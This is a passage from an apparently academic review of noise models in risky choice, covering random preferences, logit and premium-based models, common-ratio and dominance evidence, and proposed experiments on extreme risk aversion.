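In block 4, the premium for Y cannot exceed 950 kroner, the difference between the worst payoffs. With the pooled estimates, an extremely risk-averse agent therefore chooses Y about 90 per cent of the time in the premium-based model. In the random preference model, such an agent chooses X only because of trembles, and so chooses Y 95 per cent of the time. Over the nine risky questions in the block, the agent chooses the riskier lottery, X, 0.9 times on average in the premium-based model and 0.5 times in the random preference model. An analyst cannot reliably detect such a small difference from one person's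 answers, especially when also estimating that person's λ and tremble rate from 24 or 40 choices.

Keffert and Schweizer expect larger differences between models when lotteries have more than two payoffs or menus contain more than two options. They find it encouraging that the choice of noise model hardly affects the estimates in the Danish data. It is encouraging for researchers who only want to measure γ with price lists, but it also means that price lists are the wrong data for finding out which kind of noise people have.

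### Likelihoods with several peaks

The non-monotonicity of the certainty-equivalent model can also make γ hard to estimate, because the likelihood may have several peaks. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the observed choices, and an analyst estimates γ by finding the value that maximises it. With several peaks, a computer may stop at the wrong one, and even the highest may be misleading.

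One Danish participant's answers fit a γ above 1.16 in three blocks and a γ between 0.15 and 0.65 in the fourth. With shared noise, the random preference and premium-based models both give an estimate near 1. The certainty-equivalent model also has a peak there, but a higher one at 3.23. Keffert and Schweizer attribute this mainly to the certainty-equivalent gap, which shrinks again at high γ and so makes the participant's few riskier choices more probable under the model.

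In the pooled data, the certainty-equivalent likelihood is highest near the estimates from the other models. But it rises again at large values of γ, so a search that starts there could move away from the maximum. Keffert and Schweizer therefore searched a wide range of values first and then refined the best result.

Keffert and Schweizer also state that a model's likelihood has only one peak in γ, for a given λ and tremble rate, if all its choice probabilities are monotone in γ, but this isn't true in general once the model includes trembles. Suppose someone picks the riskier lottery in a pair with a switching point of 0 and the safer lottery in a pair with a switching point of 1. If γ is below 0 or above 1, only one of these choices has to be a tremble, but if γ is in between, both do. In a random preference model with λ = 10 and a 5 per cent tremble rate, the likelihood is close to 5 per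 cent at γ = −1 and γ = 2, but only 0.3 per cent at γ = 0.5. Monotone models therefore also need a careful search for the highest peak.

### Other theories of preference

All the Danish fits assume expected utility. The main alternative in this literature is rank-dependent utility, in which people weight payoffs by a transformed version of their probabilities. In a two-payoff lottery, the better payoff gets the weight w(p) instead of its probability p, and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). A common choice, due to Prelec, is

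w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^c),

where c = 1 gives back expected utility. With c = 0.65, a 10 per cent chance of the better payoff counts as 18 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance counts as 60 per cent.

Probability weighting can change the estimate of γ by more than the choice of noise model does. In block 1, an agent with γ = 0.5 chooses X only if the weight on the better payoff is at least 0.634. Under expected utility, the agent switches to X at question 7. Under the weighting above, the weight at question 7 is just below 0.634, so the agent switches at question 8. An analyst who assumes expected utility would then put γ between 0.68 and 0.97, although it is 0.5. This error doesn't come from noise, so it would affect every model in the Danish comparison, and agreement among those models doesn't prove that their estimates are right.

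In 2002, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden compared noise models under expected utility and rank-dependent utility, using data from 92 people who each faced 90 choice problems. Rank-dependent utility with random preferences and a tremble fit best. As participants gained experience during the experiment, they trembled less often and their choices moved closer to expected utility.

Wilcox reached a different ranking with data from an experiment that Hey and Orme published in 1994. Its 80 participants chose between lotteries over £0, £10, £20 and £30, and each lottery used three of the four amounts. Wilcox compared contextual utility, random preferences, ordinary additive noise and a version of Holt and Laury's ratio rule. Wilcox fitted each model with both expected and rank-dependent utility and allowed parameters to differ between people.

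Contextual utility fit best under both expected and rank-dependent utility, but on the data used for estimation it was not clearly better than random preferences or ordinary additive noise. Only the ratio rule fit significantly worse than the rest. Among the other noise models, switching from one to another improved the log-likelihood by at most 51 points, while switching from expected to rank-dependent utility improved it by 107 points for contextual utility.

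Wilcox then tested the models on a harder task, estimating them on lotteries that included £0 and using them to predict choices among lotteries over £10, £20 and £30. People made the safer choice 76 per cent of the time in the first group but only 38 per cent in the second. Here the noise model mattered more. Changing it improved the log-likelihood by up to 113 points, while rank-dependent utility added at most 21. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than each of the other models. Over the 4,000 predicted choices, a gain of 113 points means that the better model gave the average observed choice a probability about 3 per cent higher.

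The two studies are consistent, because each participant whose choices Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden analysed saw only one set of three payoffs. Wilcox points out that with one set, contextual utility and ordinary additive noise are the same model with a rescaled λ, so those data could not be used to detect the advantage he found.

The comparison also put the random preference model at a disadvantage. With several sets of payoffs, an analyst has to choose one joint distribution of utilities that works for all of them. Wilcox found a manageable one, built from gamma distributions, for only three of the four sets and left out the lotteries over £0, £20 and £30, a quarter of the data. He considers this difficulty a practical drawback of the random preference approach, though he notes that simulation methods could overcome it. The model's weaker predictions may therefore be due to the gamma distributions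 rather than the idea that preferences vary.

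## Experiments in which the two classes predict different choices

The two classes fit data from price lists about equally well, so telling them apart requires choices for which they make different predictions. Dominated lotteries are the simplest case, because random preference models predict that nobody chooses them.

### Dominated choices

Suppose the agent with γ = 0.5 chooses between X ($1 or $60) and a better version that pays $2 instead of $1. The gap in expected utility is 0.75, so the logit model with λ = 1 predicts that the agent chooses X 32 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent of the time when the alternative is a sure $5. Measuring the gap in dollars doesn't help much. The premium-based logit with λ = 1 predicts that the agent chooses X 27 per cent of the time against the better version and 17 per cent against the $5.

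A larger λ makes dominated choices rarer, but it also makes all other choices more consistent. Reducing the rate of dominated choices from 32 per cent to 2 per cent requires a λ of about 5.2, and the agent would then choose X over the sure $5 only three times in a thousand. People switch far more often than that when neither lottery dominates.

The 1998 experiment by Loomes and Sugden, described earlier, showed this mismatch. Adding a small tremble is enough to fix the random preference model, but the additive model needs noise that shrinks when one lottery is obviously better than the other.

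Dominance isn't always obvious. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered people a lottery that pays $6, $91 or $99 with probabilities 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92, and another that pays $6, $8 or $99 with probabilities 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. Most people chose the first lottery, although splitting the payoffs into matching parts shows that the second dominates it.

| Chance | Lottery with $91 | Lottery with $8 |
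|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 | $6 |
| 3% | $6 | $8 |
| 3% | $91 | $99 |
| 92% | $99 | $99 |

In the original wording, the better lottery seems to have two bad payoffs and one good one, and the worse lottery seems to have two good payoffs and one bad one. Neither class can explain a majority choosing the worse lottery, because random preferences give it zero probability and additive noise gives it a probability below one half. For γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the logit probability of choosing it is 49 per cent.

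Both classes treat a lottery as a list of payoffs and probabilities, so neither explains why the rate of dominated choices depends partly on how the experimenter words the lottery. Cases where dominance is obvious are evidence against additive noise with a fixed λ, but they don't show that people compare lotteries without error.

### Scaling down the chances of winning

Let A pay x for sure, and let B pay a larger prize y with probability p and otherwise nothing. Multiplying both chances of winning by r gives C, which pays x with probability r, and D, which pays y with probability rp. If u(0) = 0, the utility gaps are

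EU(A) − EU(B) = u(x) − p·u(y)

EU(C) − EU(D) = r·[u(x) − p·u(y)].

If noise is additive and constant in size, an agent who usually chooses A should choose C less often than A, though still more than half the time, because the gap is smaller. Under random expected utility, the agent should choose C as often as A, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, A was 3,000 for sure, B was an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and r was 0.25. As Echenique and Tserenjigmid recall, 80 per cent of participants chose A and 65 per cent chose D. A logit model matches the 80 per cent if λ times the utility gap between A and B is log 4, or 1.39. The gap between C and D is a quarter as large, so λ times that gap is 0.35 and the model predicts C with a probability of 59 per cent.

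| | Share choosing A | Share choosing C |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 80% | 35% |
| Logit on expected utility | 80% | 59% |
| Random expected utility | 80% | 80% |

Additive noise explains about half of the drop, and random expected utility explains none of it. Adding a tremble to random expected utility still explains none of the drop, because the same tremble rate changes both shares equally.

The common-ratio effect is a move from A towards D. Whether it counts as evidence against expected utility depends on the noise model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish two tests. The weak test rejects expected utility when the shares choosing A and C differ, while the strong test rejects it only when one share is above one half and the other is below. The weak test is fair under random expected utility but unfair under additive noise. The strong test is fair under both for a single agent.

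In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) examined 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations. They found the effect in 59 per cent of the designs, no effect in 30 per cent and the reverse effect in 10.5 per cent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to the same designs and found the effect in 41 per cent and its reverse in 7 per cent.

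Applying the strong test to a population is less safe. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility with logit noise. For the 60 per cent of people who mildly prefer A, λ times the utility gap is 2, and for the 40 per cent who strongly prefer B, it is −8. With r = 0.25, 53 per cent choose A but only 42 per cent choose C. The strong test would wrongly reject expected utility, because the people who mildly prefer A become much noisier in the scaled-down choice while the others remain fairly consistent.

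### Valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. They asked people which sure amount is as good as B, and which amount, won with probability r, is as good as D. Under expected utility without noise, the two amounts are equal. Their online experiment with 900 participants found no systematic difference of the kind the common-ratio effect would require. They also used paired choices by the same participants to show that noise can create the effect in people whose valuations don't show it.

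In their online appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues use an example to show that paired choices can establish little without assumptions about noise. Half the population prefers A to B and C to D, and the other half prefers B and D. The first half never errs between A and B but picks at random between C and D. The second half picks at random between A and B but never errs between C and D. Then 75 per cent choose A and 25 per cent choose C, although everyone's preferences are consistent with expected utility.

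Valuations can also mislead when the noise enters utility, because they can make an expected-utility agent seem to show the common-ratio effect. Suppose u(x) = √x, and B is an 80 per cent chance of $30. Without noise, B is worth (0.8√30)², or $19.20. If the error in utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, squaring adds its variance, and the average valuation of B becomes $19.45. For D with r = 0.25, the same error in utility is four times as large in √x, which raises the average valuation to $23.20.

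McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which would produce the effect they failed to find and so makes their result more striking. Their other test compares how often each valuation is higher, which avoids the problem if the errors are jointly symmetric. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that correlated errors can break this symmetry and produce any result, even for an agent who obeys expected utility.

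Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question how many of the chosen lotteries could have revealed the effect. They simulated an agent with prospect theory preferences, which transform probabilities, over 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. The agent reversed preference in only 383 of them, all with x between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected value of B. When they applied the strong test to the paired choices of the 900 participants, it detected the effect in 10 per cent of designs and its reverse in another 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether experiments should measure how common the effect is across all possible lotteries or test whether it exists at all.

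*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan and colleagues, 2026) measures preferences over a wider range of lotteries and reports new regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility don't explain either.

### Repeated choices and response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. They assumed that each choice reflects the true utility difference plus an error that averages zero, and that people answer faster when this total is further from zero. For each pair of lotteries, they checked whether one lottery had already been chosen in more trials than the other at every moment after the pair appeared.

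If an option is always ahead, then for any given size, realised differences larger than that size favour it at least as often as they favour the other option. The average realised difference must therefore favour it too, and since the errors average zero, so must the true difference. The argument does not assume a particular utility function or error distribution. It also covers random expected utility, because the average of expected-utility functions is itself an expected-utility function, which must rank C against D in the same way as A against B.

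In the experiment, 115 students chose one lottery from each of 18 pairs, and faced each pair 11 times. In the 12 pairs built to test expected utility, every participant was inconsistent at least once, and participants chose the same option all 11 times in only 42 per cent of cases. The method still identified a preference in 89 per cent of cases. The table covers participants for whom the method identified a preference in both choices.

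| Set | Preferred B to A | Preferred D to C |
|---|---|---|
| I | 9% | 61% |
| II | 12% | 65% |
| III | 14% | 52% |

The method treats the observed frequencies as exact, but frequencies from only 11 trials vary by chance. With logit noise and r = 0.25, an expected-utility agent who chooses A in 90 per cent of trials chooses C in 63 per cent, and has about an 18 per cent chance of choosing D in more than half of 11 trials. Chance could therefore explain some of the apparent preferences for D, but not 52 to 65 per cent.

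Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, reached a similar conclusion with another design. For most participants, adding random noise to a theory that assumes the independence axiom could not explain their departures from the axiom.

These results count against expected utility in both classes. They don't settle whether people have random preferences or make errors, because an analyst can combine either with probability weighting. Under expected utility, the results are harder to explain with random preferences, which predict no change in choice frequencies when the chances of winning shrink.

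### Consistency and the strength of preference

In cardinal models, choices become more consistent as the utility gap between the options grows. Psychologists have long observed that people make fewer errors and answer faster when the options are further apart. For economic choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite several papers by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani. These include *Choice Consistency and Strength of Preference* (2021), cited as evidence that choices are stochastic, and two 2022 papers on response times.

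Random preferences can produce almost the same pattern. As the sure amount offered against X rises, it becomes the better option under more of the preferences the agent might draw. The agent in the table has γ = 0.5.

| Sure amount | Chance of X, random preference (λ = 4) | Chance of X, logit on expected utility (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 46% | 47% |
| $5 | 22% | 25% |
| $10 | 5% | 5% |

To separate the models, the experimenter has to change the size of the gap without changing which preferences favour which option. Under expected utility, scaling down both chances of winning does this. If noise has a constant size, an agent who chooses A 80 per cent of the time should choose C 59 per cent of the time, and one who chooses A 20 per cent of the time should choose C 41 per cent. The common-ratio effect should therefore appear when the sure amount is large and reverse when it is small. McGranaghan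 and colleagues estimated each person's distance from indifference from their valuations, and found that it affected paired choices as this argument predicts.

The repeated-choice experiment gives weaker evidence. The response-time method identified a preference in 93 per cent of the choices with a sure amount and in 86 per cent of the scaled-down ones. Smaller gaps would explain the difference, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest it could also arise because a sure amount has fewer outcomes and is easier to value.

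Pooling choices across people creates a further problem, which Si (2026) illustrates in *Is Complexity the Problem?* with an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84 per cent of choices, M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58 per cent, and KitKat beat fruit snacks in 61 per cent. If everyone had the same utilities and noise depended only on the gaps between utilities, the last figure would have to be above 84 per cent. But a population in which each person has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake can produce all three figures. In that population, 39 per cent of people like fruit snacks best, and nearly everyone else ranks KitKat first and fruit snacks last.

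Consistency may also be a poor measure of how well people choose. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, show that someone can choose less randomly and still obtain lower expected utility. Randomness reflects how often a person picks the better option, but the utility lost also depends on how much better that option was. A test of cardinal models therefore needs to measure the utility difference independently of the choice frequencies that difference is meant to explain.

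### Risk aversion and the riskier spread

Models with additive noise can predict that people who are more risk-averse choose a mean-preserving spread more often. In *Does decision error decrease with risk aversion?*, Bruner (2016; in print 2017) tested this prediction. The 106 participants answered three sets of ten questions, with the order of the sets randomized for each participant. Two sets measured risk aversion with price lists of choices between a sure $5 and various lotteries. The third set had ten pairs of lotteries, and the two lotteries in each pair had the same mean. In pair k, one lottery paid $10 with probability k/10, the other paid $2k with probability one half, and both paid nothing otherwise. The fourth pair, for example, offered a 40 per cent chance of $10 or an even chance of $8.

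Seventy-nine participants were risk averse, meaning that they averaged at least five safe choices per list. About a third of them chose the safer lottery in all ten pairs, compared with nearly half of the 33 most risk-averse. In every pair, the most risk-averse group chose the riskier lottery less often than the other risk-averse participants did. An earlier version, Bruner (2008), reports that 76 per cent of risk-averse and 96 per cent of very risk-averse participants chose the safer lottery at least seven times out of ten.

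The results fit random preferences but are weaker evidence against additive noise than they seem. Bruner's argument that additive noise makes the wrong prediction uses the utility function x^(1−γ). With the textbook version, which divides by 1 − γ, and payoffs in dollars, the utility gap in these pairs rises as γ goes from zero to one, so logit also predicts that more risk-averse people make fewer mistakes. Logit's prediction depends on the scale of u, as in the theoretical examples.

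Differences in carelessness could also produce the correlation. Someone who answers at random averages five safe choices in each price list, which counts as slightly risk averse, and picks the riskier lottery in about half of the pairs with equal means. Someone who answers carefully and dislikes risk makes more safe choices in the lists and picks the riskier lottery less often in the pairs. The study would then find fewer mistakes among the more risk-averse even if risk aversion had no effect on mistakes.

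Comparing choices across pairs would separate the models better. Random preferences predict the same share of riskier choices for every lottery and its spread. This share is 12 per cent when γ = 0.5 and λ = 4. Logit with λ = 1 predicts 43 per cent in the fourth pair, where the lotteries are very similar, and 14 per cent in the tenth, where one option is $10 for sure.

A premium-based model makes a different prediction only for extremely risk-averse participants. In the second pair, a 50 per cent chance of $4 against a 20 per cent chance of $10, the CARA premium for the safer lottery peaks near α = 0.35. A participant past that peak would prefer $5 for sure to an 85 per cent chance of $10. One price list can identify such people because it offers $5 against a 90 per cent chance of $10. But the most risk-averse group includes everyone who averaged more than seven safe choices, as many people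 below the peak would. For them the premium still rises with α, so both classes predict fewer mistakes. A sharper test would separate out the participants who turned down the 90 per cent chance.

### Noise in preferences and in responses

A person can have variable tastes and also make mistakes. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, argue that explaining the evidence on dominance already requires both kinds of noise. They then show that when both are present, an analyst who allows for only one can draw wrong conclusions.

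In the main example, an agent chooses between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing, with utility x^a. The exponent a is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 1.4 on each occasion. The sure $5 has the higher expected utility whenever a is below 1, which happens 60 per cent of the time. After the draw, the agent chooses with logit errors, with λ = 1.

| Type of noise | Chance of the riskier choice |
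|---|---|
| Varying exponent only | 40% |
| Logit errors only, a = 0.9 | 43% |
| Both | 52% |

Bhatia and Loomes report 53 per cent for the last case. With either type of noise alone, the agent chooses the sure amount more often, but with both, it chooses the gamble more often. When a is 1.4, the gamble is better by 3.0 units of utility, so the agent almost always takes it. When a is 0.4, the sure amount is better by only 0.65 units, so errors are frequent. Errors therefore reverse many of the preferences for the sure amount but few of those for the gamble.

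Variation in tastes can reverse comparisons of risk aversion between people. Bhatia and Loomes imagine a man who takes the gamble 53 per cent of the time and a woman who takes it 47 per cent of the time. If the man's tastes vary and the woman's don't, his average exponent could be about 0.9 and hers about 0.95. He would then be more risk averse than she is, although he gambles more often.

Models with only response errors, fitted to simulated agents with both kinds of noise, underestimated the risk aversion of very risk-averse agents and made risk-neutral and slightly risk-seeking agents look risk averse. Models with both kinds of noise recovered the right values. This is another reason, besides the lack of monotonicity, to doubt high or low estimates of risk aversion from additive-noise models.

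Mixed noise can produce a common-ratio effect. Bhatia and Loomes consider an agent who is risk neutral and weights probabilities correctly on average, but whose weighting varies from trial to trial. The agent chooses between a sure $8 and an 80 per cent chance of $10, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $8 and a 20 per cent chance of $10. The most common choice switches from the safer to the riskier option, but with their parameters the agent chooses the sure amount only about 52 per cent of the time, and the riskier option in the second choice only about 50.3 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky found 80 and 65 per cent. The example therefore shows that the majority choice can mislead, but it does not explain the size of the observed effect.

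### A test with equal or nearly equal worst payoffs

No experiment appears to have tested the discontinuity at infinity directly. An experimenter could use the earlier pair in which X pays $(4 + e), $6 or $14 with equal probability, and Y pays $4 with probability 1/3 or $9 with probability 2/3. Participants would choose between X and Y repeatedly, with different values of e. The table gives predictions for someone with γ = 6 under random preferences with λ = 2.5 and under logit on certainty equivalents with λ = 10 per dollar.

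| e | γ above which X is better again | Chance of Y, random preference | Chance of Y, certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | almost 100% | 71% |
| 5 cents | 7.0 | 93% | 59% |
| 10 cents | 5.7 | 30% | 46% |
| 20 cents | 4.2 | 1% | 23% |

One participant of this kind could provide useful evidence. With e = 0 and a 5 per cent tremble, the random preference model predicts Y in 95 per cent of trials. Someone who followed this model would have a 92 per cent chance of choosing Y at least 18 times in 20 trials, compared with 4 per cent for someone who followed the certainty-equivalent model. The experimenter would also need other pairs to estimate each person's λ, since a sufficiently precise cardinal agent would choose Y nearly every time too.

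Finding such people is much harder. If the pooled random preference estimates for the Danish sample describe how tastes vary in the population, about three people in 10,000 have a γ above 4, and about two in a million have one above 6. The true shares might be quite different, because these figures extrapolate far beyond the questions in that study, which couldn't distinguish between values of γ above 2.21.

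Identifying extremely risk-averse people requires unusual questions. A person with γ above 4.8 prefers a sure $4.80 to an even chance of $4 or $100, and one with γ above 8.3 prefers even a sure $4.40 to the same gamble. But someone who gives these answers might instead have misunderstood the question, or might always choose the option that looks safer, as three of the Danish participants seem to have done. The experimenter would therefore have to include choices with an obvious answer to expose such rules, and repeat the screening questions on another day.

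A more practical experiment would test whether choices become noisier as a preference weakens, without trying to reach the limit. A suitable pair of lotteries is the earlier even chance of $1 or $5 and its spread, which pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $21 with probability 0.1. Under CRRA, the premium for the safer lottery peaks near γ = 0.9, an ordinary level of risk aversion. The table uses λ = 2.5 for random preferences and λ = 3 per dollar for the premium-based logit.

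| γ | Premium for the safer lottery | Chance of the spread, random preference | Chance of the spread, premium-based logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 cents | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 51 cents | 0.7% | 18% |
| 3 | 32 cents | 0.06% | 28% |

Here the two models predict effects in opposite directions. By the same Danish estimates, about 4 per cent of people have a γ above 2, so a sample of 1,000 would include around 40 of them. The experimenter could multiply all the payoffs by ten to make the differences large enough to matter to subjects, without changing the CRRA rankings.

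Probability weighting would complicate the interpretation, because the spread gives a small chance of a large prize and people who overweight small chances might choose it for that reason. It helps to vary e while keeping the probabilities fixed, and to estimate each person's weighting from separate choices. The experimenter should also measure risk aversion and noise with different questions, so that careless participants aren't mistaken for moderately risk-averse ones, as may have happened in Bruner's study.
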